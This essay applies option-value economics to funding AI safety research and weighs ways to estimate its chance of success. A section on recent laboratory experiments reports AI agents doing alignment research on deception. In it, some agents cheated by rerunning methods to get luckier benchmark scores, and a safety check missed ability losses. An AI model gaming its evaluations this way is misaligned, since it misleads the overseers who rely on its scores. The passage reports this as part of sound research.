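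According to A. Myrick Freeman's chapter in *Valuing Changes in Hazardous Waste Risks* (Smith, Desvousges and Freeman, 1985), Weisbrod seems to have thought it obvious that people unsure whether they would use a good would pay more than their expected surplus to keep it available. Long disagreed and called this extra amount, known as option value, "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", meaning that adding it to the surplus would count the same benefit twice. Lindsay replied that it was more like an insurance premium, paid for relief from worry about whether the good would be available.

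In 1971 Cicchetti and Freeman offered a proof that option value is positive for anyone who dislikes risk and is unsure whether they will want the good. A year later Schmalensee showed that it could be positive or negative. The sign mattered because analysts normally used expected surplus, which leaves out option value. If Cicchetti and Freeman were right, these analysts were undervaluing every wilderness threatened by a dam.

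Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, worked out why the two proofs disagreed. Both start from the same inequality, which holds for anyone whose utility rises more slowly as their income grows:

0 ≤ average of [marginal utility × (option price − surplus)]

The average covers every possible outcome, weighted by probability, and marginal utility is measured after the person has paid the option price. If a dollar is worth the same to the person in every outcome, marginal utility drops out of the inequality, and the option price must be at least as large as the expected surplus. If a dollar is worth more in some outcomes than in others, the inequality doesn't determine which is larger.

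Cicchetti and Freeman implicitly assumed that a person has the same income whether or not they turn out to want the good, and is equally happy in both cases as long as the good is available. Together these assumptions make a dollar worth the same to the person in both cases. Schmalensee made neither assumption. Anderson thought Cicchetti and Freeman's proof was correct but of little practical use, because it describes an option that guarantees its buyer a fixed level of utility whatever happens.

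*Option Price and Option Value* gives the example of a skier who can't be sure their knees will hold up. If bad knees also bring medical bills, a fixed payment to keep the slope open would be due even when the skier is short of money and can't ski. This skier may prefer to buy a lift ticket each time they ski, and their option value could be negative. A skier with good insurance would have money left over after giving up ski trips, so their option value would be positive.

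### When delivery is the uncertain part

People can be fairly sure they will want to avoid dying in a catastrophe. For safety research, the main uncertainty is whether the programme will reduce that risk. This uncertainty about supply is easier to analyse than uncertainty about demand, because the person's tastes stay the same whatever happens.

Richard Bishop made this point in 1982 and found a positive option value for projects that replace an uncertain supply with a certain one. Freeman replied in 1985 that Bishop had covered only one case. In another, people know what they will have without the project but are unsure whether the project will work, and Freeman concluded that option value could then be positive or negative. The programme fits this second case, at least while we hold the baseline risk fixed.

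Graham-Tomasi and Myers found that, in Freeman's case, option value can't be negative if a person who has paid the option price values an extra dollar equally whether or not the project delivers. The worked example meets this condition because someone who has paid 0.153 has 0.847 left to consume either way, and the benefit of success is added on top.

The answer changes if people are paid to give up the programme instead of paying to get it. At *p* = 0.2, a sure extra 0.22 of a year's consumption would make up for losing the programme, because consuming 1.22 instead of 1 raises utility by 0.18. Making up for the loss of certain success would take nine extra years' worth of consumption in a single year, so the expected compensation is a fifth of that, or 1.8. The option price is therefore far below the expected surplus, and option value is strongly negative. Graham-Tomasi and Myers prove that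 option value measured this way can never be positive when the status quo is safe, the project is risky, and income and tastes don't depend on the outcome.

In *Toward a New Option Value*, Larson and McConnell (1988) treat option value as the difference between two risk premiums. A risk premium is what a person would give up to swap a gamble for its average. A free programme with a 1 in 5 chance of success is as good as a gamble that gives 10 units of consumption one time in five and 1 unit otherwise. The gamble's average gain is 1.8, but a person with this utility function would give up 1.58 of it to avoid the uncertainty, which leaves 0.22. Larson and McConnell's approach also explains why disliking risk doesn't by itself determine the sign of option value, since a project can add to the risks people face or reduce them.

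Graham-Tomasi and Myers prefer the compensation version when a funder is choosing among several projects, because ranking projects by the most people would pay can put them in the wrong order. In the worked example that ranking is correct, because the most people would pay for a programme always rises with the expected utility it brings. What people would pay is also the natural measure for a programme that doesn't exist yet and that they would have to fund.

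### Other ways to split the bill

A funder could also charge people something in either case and more after success. In 1981 the economist Daniel Graham described the full set of payment pairs that leave a person exactly as well off, in expectation, as they would be without the project. He called it the willingness-to-pay locus. For the worked example, with *s* as the payment after success and *f* as the payment after failure, the locus is

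*p*/(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*) = 1 + 0.9*p*

At *p* = 0.2 it includes these pairs:

| Payment after success | Payment after failure | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.474 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 0.300 | 0.105 | 0.144 |
| 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| 0 | 0.184 | 0.147 |

The first row gives the expected surplus and the third gives the option price. In the last row, people pay only if the research fails, and even this odd arrangement raises more on average than charging them only if it works.

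The fair-bet point is the pair of payments, one after success and one after failure, with the highest average. At that point, taking one more dollar after success would hurt exactly as much as taking one more after failure. If a dollar hurt less in one case, the funder could raise more on average by shifting some of the payment to that case. In the worked example, people consume 1 unit in both cases before any payment is deducted, so a dollar hurts equally when the two payments are equal. The fair-bet point is therefore the option price.

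That changes if a dollar is worth more in one case than in the other. Graham's examples are a dam whose water farmers need most in dry years and a national park that people value more when they visit it. A fixed tax combined with a charge for water or entry collects more from people when they benefit more.

### If success also makes people rich

Successful safety research might do more than lower the risk of catastrophe. It might also allow people to use powerful AI systems that would otherwise be too dangerous, and become richer as a result. Suppose that success also doubles a person's consumption in the year when they pay, from 1 unit to 2, and that failure leaves it at 1. With *p* = 0.2 the figures become:

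- option price: 0.249
- expected surplus: 0.295
- average payment at the fair-bet point: 0.353

All three are higher than before, because the extra consumption is itself a benefit. Option value is now negative, as it was for the skier with medical bills, because a fixed payment takes money from people in the four cases out of five where they are still comparatively poor. If they pay only after success, they have 2 units by then and can give up as much as 1.47.

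At the fair-bet point, a person pays 0.153 if the programme fails and 1.153 if it succeeds, which leaves them with 0.847 either way. The 0.153 is the option price from the original example, and the additional 1 paid on success is the whole windfall. A real tax could not collect that much, but the result suggests that a funder could pay for some of the research out of the gains from success.

The researchers must be paid whether or not the programme succeeds. Suppose it costs 0.30 a person. A fixed payment can't cover this, because the most people would accept is the option price, 0.249. The fair-bet payments cover it on average, but if the programme fails, the funder collects only 0.153 and is 0.147 short. An outside investor could agree to make up that shortfall in return for the 0.853 left over if the programme succeeds. At fair odds, the investor's expected profit is about 0.05.

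The deal is only good for someone who doesn't share in the boom. If success also makes the investor rich, they would pay when money is scarce and collect when they have plenty. With the example's utility function, an extra unit is worth a quarter as much to someone consuming 2 units as to someone consuming 1, so this investor should refuse. A single country might find foreign investors whose fortunes don't depend on its programme, but if the whole world grows rich together, there is nobody outside to sell the risk to.

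The funder would also need to know whether the programme had succeeded, which nobody can observe directly. A tax could instead depend on something visible, such as people's incomes or the profits of AI developers. Income taxes already do this to some extent, since people who become rich pay more. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty*, his 1984 reply to two critics, Graham points out that it is very hard to design a tax that collects the same amount from someone whatever happens to them. He argues that collecting the right amount in each case may be no harder.

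The amount people paid through an income tax would depend on their income, not on whether the programme succeeded, and AI could make people much richer even if the programme achieved nothing. Delaying payment would then help because people would have more to pay with. If consumption doubled whether or not the research worked, people could pay a fixed 0.53 in that richer year for the same 1 in 5 chance of success (with certain success still worth 0.9), compared with 0.153 out of today's consumption. This is an argument for borrowing against future growth, and it would apply equally to research that was certain to work.

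### Which measure to use

Graham argues that the option price is exactly the right measure when similar people share a single risk and the cost is certain. Safety research fits the last two conditions well, because if the programme lowers the risk it does so for everyone, and the funder knows the budget in advance. But people are less alike than the worked example assumes. They differ in income and in their views about whether the research will work, so no single payment represents them all.

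The shared risk makes the funder's revenue uncertain. When a million people might each visit a park, the number who come is fairly predictable, so entry charges bring in a nearly certain sum. In that situation, Graham recommends the payments with the highest average. But payments due only if safety research succeeds either all arrive or none do. At *p* = 0.2, a funder who relied on them would have an 80% chance of having no money to pay the researchers.

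The case for using expected surplus would be stronger if people could pay once the outcome was clear. In *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) considers this possibility, along with markets for claims that pay out in particular circumstances. He concludes that neither is available in practice, so the option price is the correct measure. Graham goes further, arguing that even if everyone had fair insurance, the project would be worth the average payment at the fair-bet point, not the expected surplus. He also doubts that existing markets would insure a risk that the project itself creates.

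Yet analysts almost always use expected surplus, as *Option Price and Option Value* acknowledges, even though economists generally accept that the option price is correct in theory. Expected surplus is more practical for parks and rivers because analysts can estimate surplus from what people spend on travelling there, while finding out their option prices usually requires an expensive survey. Schmalensee added that expected surplus was the best approximation available, since the error could go either way. Peter Bohm replied that analysts can't calculate expected surplus either, because nobody knows how likely each person is to want the good.

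Graham-Tomasi and Myers's objection seems stronger. An error of unknown sign may not cancel out over many projects as a random error would. The practical case for expected surplus is even weaker for safety research, because there are no travel costs to observe. Expected surplus and the option price both require the same success probability and utility function, and an analyst who has these can calculate the option price with one more line of arithmetic.

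Another defence of expected values is Arrow and Lind's 1970 result, reported by Reiling and Anderson, that the cost of bearing a risk almost disappears when enough people share it. This holds for a dam with a fixed output, because each taxpayer's share of any loss becomes tiny as the population grows. But when the risk of catastrophe falls, each person gets the whole reduction in their own risk of dying, however many others benefit too. In the worked example, a larger population therefore leaves the gap for each person unchanged.

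Even the option price leaves out the other choices people must make while still uncertain. They decide how much to save and what to plan for long before they learn whether AI has become safer, if they ever do. Graham-Tomasi warns that the usual expected-utility calculation may then no longer describe their preferences. This problem does not arise in the worked example, where the payment is the only choice.

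Expected surplus can still serve as a quick check. Graham-Tomasi notes that if option value is known to be positive, a project whose expected surplus exceeds its cost must also have an option price above its cost. A programme that costs 1 percent of a year's consumption passes at *p* = 0.2, where the expected surplus is 9.5 percent. One that costs 12 percent fails, so the funder has to work out the option price before turning it down. If success would also make people rich, the check is unreliable, because a programme costing 27 percent would pass it and still cost more than the fixed payment people would accept.

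## Where could a probability of success come from?

The worked example uses a 1 in 5 chance of success mainly because it keeps the arithmetic easy. A real funder would need grounds for the number. They could look at how often past research succeeded, reason about hard problems in general, ask people in the field, or look at what safety researchers have achieved so far.

### Records of past research

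Drug companies run so many trials that analysts can count how often the trials succeed. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used 406,038 trial records covering more than 21,000 compounds. Forecasters apply rates like these to drugs still in development. *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* puts a therapy's chance of reaching the market at 10.8 percent in the first phase of human trials, 16 percent in the second and 44.1 percent in the third.

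A reference class is a group of similar past cases, and it isn't obvious which one a safety programme belongs to. If a new alignment technique is like a drug entering its first trials, *p* is 0.108 and the option price in the worked example is 8.9 percent of a year's consumption. If it is like a drug in its last trials, the option price is 28 percent. A programme costing 12 percent of a year's consumption would cost more than the option price in the first case and much less in the second.

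Energy research has fewer repeated cases, so the US government has turned to expert panels. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) describes how six panels judged programmes at the Department of Energy. The department had calculated the benefits by assuming that every programme would meet its technical goals, which amounts to setting *p* at 1. The panels instead drew decision trees, which branch at each uncertain step, and put a probability on each branch. They compared what would happen with and without federal funding, and counted only the difference as the programme's benefit.

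The National Academies, the council's parent body, separate the chance that a programme meets its goals from the chance that the market then accepts the result. A similar distinction applies to safety research, because a technique lowers the risk only if developers use it. If a technique has a 40 percent chance of working, and a 50 percent chance that developers adopt it if it works, *p* is 20 percent.

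The National Research Council's panel on hybrid cars had nine members and met twice. One of the department's goals was to develop, by 2010, a battery that would last 15 years and cost $20 per kilowatt. The panel thought this unlikely, so it also estimated the chances of meeting the goal by 2020 and of reaching the same performance at $28 per kilowatt. It warned that small differences in these probabilities led to large differences in the estimated benefits, because Americans buy 16 to 17 million new vehicles a year.

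Several of the panels gave their programme very little chance of meeting its goals on time. The council pointed out that late or partial success could still be worth a lot. That is less reassuring for AI safety, because a technique that arrives after the dangerous system may be useless.

Medical researchers have a poor record of forecasting the success of their own research. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked lead investigators for the chance that their own new trial would succeed, in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022). Among the 104 trials with results, the average forecast was 59.6 percent, but only 43.3 percent of the trials succeeded. Measured by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, the investigators did no better than someone who answers 50 percent every time. Their forecasts of timing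 were much worse. On average, they gave themselves a 72 percent chance of finishing on schedule, but only 13 percent of trials did.

The investigators' forecasts still helped to distinguish trials that succeeded from trials that failed. If we pick one of each, the successful trial had the higher forecast about three times in four. A funder could therefore use researchers' forecasts to rank proposals and take the overall success rate from another source. But only about one in six of the investigators replied to the survey, so the results may not hold for the rest.

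Energy forecasters have made the opposite mistake. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of energy costs against the actual costs in 2019. Statistical models did better than experts, but both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The researchers caution that they studied one period and a group of related technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Even so, a funder can't correct for bias just by assuming that every forecast is too optimistic.

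AI safety has no record comparable to the drug industry's, and time alone won't produce one. Other people can check the result of a drug trial, but nobody can directly observe whether a safety programme has succeeded. Someone could count how often safety researchers produce a technique that works in tests, or how often developers adopt one. Those counts would help estimate the early branches of a decision tree, but there would still be no data on how much an adopted technique reduces the danger.

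### Problems of unknown difficulty

In a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests a way to estimate the chance of success when there is no good reference class. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty *D*, the total resources needed to solve it, and that spending less achieves nothing. The funder doesn't know *D*, perhaps not even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt proposes choosing a plausible range and treating every doubling within it as equally likely to contain *D* (a log-uniform distribution).

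If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance that *D* lies between two levels of total spending, *a* and *b*, is

ln(*b*/*a*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose that making advanced AI safe would cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion, and that each doubling of spending within that range is equally likely to bring success. The range contains about ten doublings, so going from $10 billion to $20 billion has a ln 2 / ln 1,000, or 10 percent, chance of success. If the upper end is $1,000 trillion, about ten years of the world's output, the range contains twice as many doublings and the chance falls to 5 percent.

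These are the chances before anyone has spent anything. If people have already spent $10 billion and clearly haven't solved the problem, *D* must be above $10 billion. The chance that the next $10 billion solves it is then ln 2 / ln 100, or 15 percent.

That update only works if people would recognise success, which is doubtful for AI safety. If they wouldn't, the model gives a 1 in 3 chance that the first $10 billion has already solved the problem. The chance that the second $10 billion makes the difference stays at 10 percent.

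| Assumed range for *D* | Chance that $10–20 billion solves it, before any spending | Chance once $10 billion has failed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $100 billion | 15% | 30% |
| $5 billion to $1 trillion | 13% | 15% |
| $1 billion to $1 trillion | 10% | 15% |
| $1 billion to $1,000 trillion | 5% | 6% |

The answer depends mostly on the assumed range, since the only other inputs are the amounts spent. It is easy to choose too narrow a range. By Cotton-Barratt's rough test, someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude should put no more than 30 percent of the probability in any tenfold span. A range from $1 billion to $1 trillion has three such spans with a third of the probability each, so using it assumes slightly too much knowledge.

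The choice of an upper end for the range is partly a judgment about whether the problem can be solved at all. The widest range puts half the probability above $1 trillion, which is more than anyone is likely to spend. Keeping the upper end at $1 trillion and assuming an even chance that no amount of money would be enough gives the same 5 and 6 percent.

Cotton-Barratt also considers the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, for someone who has no idea how much spending a problem will take. If people have spent *z* without success, the chance that one more small unit of spending succeeds is α/*z*, where a higher α means an easier problem. Doubling the total then succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−α), which is 50 percent if α is 1 and 7 percent if α is 0.1. He can't see how to work out α by reasoning alone, and suggests estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have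 solved. This again requires a record of past problems, and a list of solved problems leaves out the unsolved ones.

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that the uncertainty affects the estimate less than one might expect. The upper end enters the formula through a logarithm, so multiplying it by 1,000 only halved the first answer above. His example is nuclear fusion, with spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. Each extra dollar then yields about $22 in benefits. If the chance of success were only 5 percent, each extra dollar would still yield more than $2.

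This is a good defence when the benefit is many times the cost. In the worked example, a programme that costs 1 percent of a year's consumption is worth buying at a success probability of 15, 10 or 5 percent. A programme that costs 12 percent is worth buying at 20 percent but not at any of these lower probabilities.

The defence also assumes that a solution is possible and that current spending is roughly enough to find it. Cotton-Barratt accepts that either assumption can be false. For instance, sending people to other stars may be possible, but nobody expects the next billion dollars to be enough to do it.

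The chance of making a difference also depends on what everyone else spends. With the range of $1 billion to $1 trillion, an extra $10 billion has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem if others have spent $10 billion, but only a 1.4 percent chance if they have spent $100 billion. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) pointed out in a technical report that extra work is worth more if the solution is needed early, because others will have done less by then. So a funder who expects dangerous AI systems soon could reasonably assign the same programme a higher *p* than one who expects them in 40 years, as long as the programme can finish in time.

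### What people in the field believe

Some people have tried to estimate directly what safety research achieves. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a forum post written some years before it appeared, starts from the whole AI safety community. The inputs are that:

- the community has lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.01 to 2 percentage points
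- it has between 300 and 10,000 members
- each member costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year
- members have worked in the field for three to seven years on average

By this estimate, removing one basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. Most of this nearly 700-fold spread comes from the first input, which is a guess. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the community had achieved more than the range allows.

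Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would lower the risk by 0.08 percentage points at the expensive end of this range and by more than 55 percentage points at the cheap end. The second figure is larger than most estimates of the entire risk, so the cheap end can't apply to a programme of that size. In general, an average over past spending is a weak guide to what the next $10 billion would do.

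Even at the expensive end of the range, the fall of 0.08 points is what the worked example would give with a success probability of 0.16. But NunoSempere estimated only the good that the community has done, and said it isn't clear that its overall effect has been positive, so a range that begins above zero can't show that safety research works.

The post also shows how easily mistakes enter these figures. It cites default values from Rethink Priorities, a research group, of a 0.6 percent reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts them to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6 means percentage points, the correct range is $130 million to $330 million per basis point, about 80 times as much. Rethink Priorities meant its values as an illustration. A funder who used the converted figure would think safety research far cheaper than those values imply.

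We can't test any of these estimates against outcomes. NunoSempere notes that a randomised trial would require many copies of the world, with safety research in only some of them. In fields where outcomes are known, experts have often been overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that the true cost or performance of a technology has too often fallen outside the range experts gave. If safety researchers are similarly overconfident, even a 700-fold range may be too narrow.

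Experts can do better when they judge something closer to their own experience. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customising they need. Analysts then use data on older technologies to turn the ratings into cost forecasts. In tests on solar and wind power, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

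A funder could similarly ask safety researchers whether a technique will still work on larger models, or how much it would slow a developer down. The answers might well be reliable, but using them to estimate how much the technique would reduce the risk of catastrophe would still require the kind of past data that AI safety lacks.

### What laboratories have shown

Recent experiments give funders more concrete evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI developer Anthropic, and chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, inventing facts, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

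For each behaviour, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the agent tried to raise the score. The rules banned agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

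Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

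The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced models' flattery, political bias and vulnerability to some ways of bypassing their safeguards. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. That task is closer to the problem of controlling systems more capable than people.

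Succeeding on ten behaviours out of ten doesn't mean that safety research has a 100 percent success rate, because Chen and colleagues picked behaviours that public benchmarks can measure and matched each one with a model that had room to improve. They warn that the results may not carry over to research where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, or to failures that are rare or still unknown. Those could be the failures that matter most in a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt similarly argues that one part of a research problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty, so solving the other parts helps very little.

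A benchmark score also doesn't measure how much danger the research removes. Closing 85 percent of the gap on deception tests removes an unknown share of the danger from deceptive AI, not necessarily 85 percent. The models were small, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In a more realistic test, a Claude model wrote training data for an early version of a stronger model, which then scored 65 percent, close to the 72 percent of the version that Anthropic released. But the agents had tuned the data to raise the score on that same test.

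The results can still change a funder's estimate, but how much they should depends on how much more likely such results are if the programme is going to succeed than if it is going to fail. A funder who starts at *p* = 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4. If the results are twice as likely when the programme is going to succeed, the odds become 2 to 4 and *p* rises to 0.33. If agents would fix measurable misbehaviour equally well either way, *p* stays at 0.2. Since the experiment covers the part of the problem where progress is easiest to see, the updated *p* should probably be closer to 0.2 than to 0.33.

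Cheaper research could matter more. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and paid human researchers $150 an hour. If automation made all safety research ten times cheaper, another $10 billion would buy what now costs $100 billion. Under the log-uniform model, with a range of $1 billion to $1 trillion and $10 billion already spent, the chance that this money brings success would rise from 10 to about 35 percent. But the saving may not extend to the hard parts of the research. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a system has worked on its own for days, so each experiment on them would take much longer than half an hour.

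### When research makes things worse

Safety research can do harm, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that a failed programme only costs money. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which may speed up the development of more powerful systems. Research could also convince a developer that a dangerous system is safe. NunoSempere adds that warnings about powerful AI may have attracted people who wanted that power for themselves, and notes that the community that much of the safety field grew out of was involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

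To allow for harm, we replace the success probability times the benefit with

(chance of help × size of help) − (chance of harm × size of harm)

In the worked example, a 0.2 chance of lowering the risk by 0.5 percentage points gives an expected fall of 0.1 points. If the programme also has a 0.1 chance of raising the risk by 0.5 points, the expected fall halves to 0.05 points. Multiplying by 180 as before gives 0.09 in utility, instead of 0.18. The table shows other cases.

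| Chance of harm | Rise in risk if harm occurs (points) | Expected fall in risk (points) | Value in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.10 | −0.18 |

In the last row, help and harm are equally likely, but the harm is twice as large. People should refuse this programme even if it were free, and would want an extra 22 percent of a year's consumption to accept it. A high chance of success therefore isn't enough to justify funding. The harm can also exceed the largest possible help, because research can remove at most the 1 percent baseline risk but could add much more.

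Faster development does harm partly by leaving less time for other safety work. Suppose that others would spend $100 billion on safety before the dangerous systems arrive. With a range of $1 billion to $1 trillion, the chance of solving the problem in time is 66.7 percent. A programme that adds $10 billion of research, but makes the systems arrive sooner so that others spend only $80 billion, lowers the chance to 65.1 percent. If others spent $95 billion instead, the programme would raise the chance to 67.4 percent. In this model, a programme helps only if it adds more safety work than it displaces.

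False confidence can undo the benefit of research that works. A system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if released, and a 10 percent chance of being released, poses an overall risk of 1 percent. If research halves the danger of a release, but the better test results make the developer three times as likely to release the system, the overall risk rises to 1.5 percent. If the research improved the test results without making the system safer, the risk would be 3 percent. A full valuation would also count the benefits of the extra releases, which may be large.

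The August 2026 experiment shows how test results could mislead. Agents that worked on only one benchmark didn't find improvements that carried over to others. The check for damage to general abilities missed drops of up to 12 points in how well models followed instructions, because the test samples were too small to rule out chance. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier score. The researchers caught these problems because they were looking for them, and a developer in a hurry to release a product might look less hard.

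Some kinds of safety research carry more risk of harm than others. NunoSempere considers technical safety work relatively harmless, and interpretability especially so. Much of the harm from publicity has probably happened already, since investors and governments no longer need safety researchers to tell them that AI could be powerful. Work that developers would do anyway, such as making a chatbot more obedient, adds little safety and may speed up a release. Theoretical work with no commercial use is less likely to speed anything up, though perhaps nobody will ever use it.

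None of the sources covered here gives a figure for the chance of harm. The kind of panel that judged the energy programmes could add a branch for harm to the decision tree and estimate its probability. Investigators tend to be too optimistic about their own trials, so the funder should get this estimate from someone other than the applicants.

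## Whose estimate of success should count?

People disagree about how likely safety research is to work, and the option price depends on what they believe. In the worked example, someone who gives the programme an even chance would pay up to 31 percent of a year's consumption, while someone who gives it a 1 in 20 chance would pay up to about 4 percent. A funder who surveys the public will get both answers, and must then decide whether to use them as given or correct the beliefs behind them.

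### Asking people for an option price

Economists often measure option prices with an imaginary referendum. They describe a policy, state what it would cost each household, and ask for a yes or no vote. Each person sees one randomly chosen cost, so the share who vote yes at $50 shows what share would pay at least $50. Households would owe the money whatever the outcome, so the votes reveal option prices based on the voters' own beliefs.

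*Individual Option Prices for Climate Change Mitigation* (Cameron 2002) combined a vote of this kind with questions about what each voter expected. The 602 respondents were economics students aged 17 to 23. Each saw their region's average temperature, 63.5°F, and forecast the average for 2011 to 2020, with a range they were 95 percent sure would contain it. Cameron then showed them forecasts attributed to government scientists and environmental groups, which varied between questionnaires, and let them revise their own. The students' forecasts averaged 66.7°F, with a typical range of about 64 to 70°F.

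Next, she asked them to imagine policies that would keep the local climate as it had been in 1987–1996, at an extra cost to their household of $5 to $300 a month. Overall, 72 percent voted yes. Support fell from 88 percent at $5 to 62 percent at $150 and 52 percent at $200. At $300 it was 71 percent, but only 21 students saw that price.

To turn the votes into option prices, Cameron assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of income. Leaving out random variation between voters, this gives

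option price = *Y* × (1 − e^(−*A*/β))

*Y* is income, *A* is the benefit the person expects from preventing the change, and β is the weight of income in the vote. In her preferred model, *A* is generally larger for students who expect more warming and for those who are more certain of their forecast. For an average student, the option price is $228 a month, or about 4.5 percent of expected income. The table shows how the option price would change if everyone held different beliefs.

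| Expected warming without the policies | Option price with students' actual uncertainty | Option price with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own forecasts | $228 | $490 |
| 1°C | $171 | $363 |
| 2°C | $262 | $526 |

Doubling the expected warming raises the option price by about half, and removing the uncertainty roughly doubles it. Cameron explains the effect of uncertainty by saying that people see warming as bad. That explanation works only if each further degree matters less than the last, as it does in her fitted model. If each further degree hurt more than the last, uncertainty would make doing nothing look worse, and people should pay more to avoid it.

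The dollar figures are much less reliable than the direction of the effects. Most students voted yes even at the highest costs, so the model estimates their limits by extrapolation. Its median option price of $315 is higher than any cost students faced in the survey. The effect of uncertainty also varies between models. It was absent from Cameron's simplest model and only weakly significant in her preferred one, although the published version, *Individual option prices for climate change mitigation*, reports a statistically significant effect. *Waiting or acting now?*, another climate survey, found the opposite effect, with people supporting a preservation policy more strongly when told the damage was uncertain.

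Both results concern uncertainty about the danger. Cameron told her students that the policies would definitely work, so only their beliefs about what would happen without the policies varied. With a safety programme, it is also uncertain whether the programme will achieve anything.

### The cost of an unreliable policy

Analysts who value environmental rules usually assume that the rules will work. In 1998 the EPA issued a rule to cut pollution from paper mills. *The Welfare Cost of Uncertainty in Policy Outcomes* (Schlee and Smith, 2016) reports that the rule largely achieved the predicted cut in chloroform, but other toxic air pollutants fell by only half as much as predicted and particle pollution didn't fall at all.

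Schlee and Smith propose an index of what this kind of uncertainty costs people. It measures how much compensation a person would need to accept an uncertain level of environmental quality instead of getting the average level for certain. As a share of the value of the whole service, the index is approximately

½ × [*s* × (*r* − *n*) + θ] × σ²/*q*²

Here *q* is the level of quality before the policy, σ² is the variance of the level after it, *s* is the value of the service as a share of income, and *r* measures how much the person dislikes gambles over income. The amount the person would pay for one more unit of quality rises by *n* percent when income rises by 1 percent, and falls by θ percent when quality rises by 1 percent.

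Because *s* is probably below 3 percent, the result depends mostly on the variance and on θ, which Schlee and Smith put between 1 and 3. If θ is 2 and quality typically varies by 15 percent, uncertainty lowers the value of the whole service by about 2 percent. That loss can be a large part of the benefit of a modest improvement. For California, they estimate that uncertainty should lower the usual benefit figure by about 10 percent for ozone and about 12 percent for particle pollution. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It uses variation in pollution readings to represent uncertainty about the policy, but readings can vary even when a rule works as intended.

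If air quality was already uncertain before the policy, the index uses the change in variance instead, so a policy that makes air quality more predictable earns a bonus.

In the worked example the index is zero. θ is 0 because each percentage point of survival is worth the same to the person, and *r* and *n* cancel because both are 2. An analyst who has already multiplied the benefit by *p* should therefore not subtract another 10 percent for the risk that the research fails.

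### Do people believe the stated odds?

A survey can include the chance of failure in its description of the policy. Researchers often do this with a choice experiment, in which people choose between packages that differ in several features, such as the size of the benefit, the chance of getting it and the cost. From these choices, the researchers can estimate how much more people would pay for a better chance of getting the benefit.

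The closest example to safety research is *Valuing publicly sponsored research projects*, by Burghart, Cameron and Gerdes. Their survey stated two risks that AI safety research also faces: that a public research programme would fail outright, and that private companies would make it redundant by producing a substitute. The paper adjusts for respondents who changed the scenario in their heads or ignored parts of it by calculating what people would have paid if they had done neither.

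Respondents seem to bring their own beliefs about outcomes. *Incorporating outcome uncertainty and prior outcome beliefs in stated preferences* reports a choice experiment on conservation under climate change. People disliked policies with more uncertain outcomes, and their prior beliefs accounted for a significant part of that dislike. Stating the "objective" odds therefore doesn't guarantee that people use them. *Scenario adjustment in stated preference research* describes a similar problem with programmes to reduce personal health risks, where people assumed that their own case would differ from the description. It proposes asking follow-up questions about what respondents assumed and correcting the estimates statistically.

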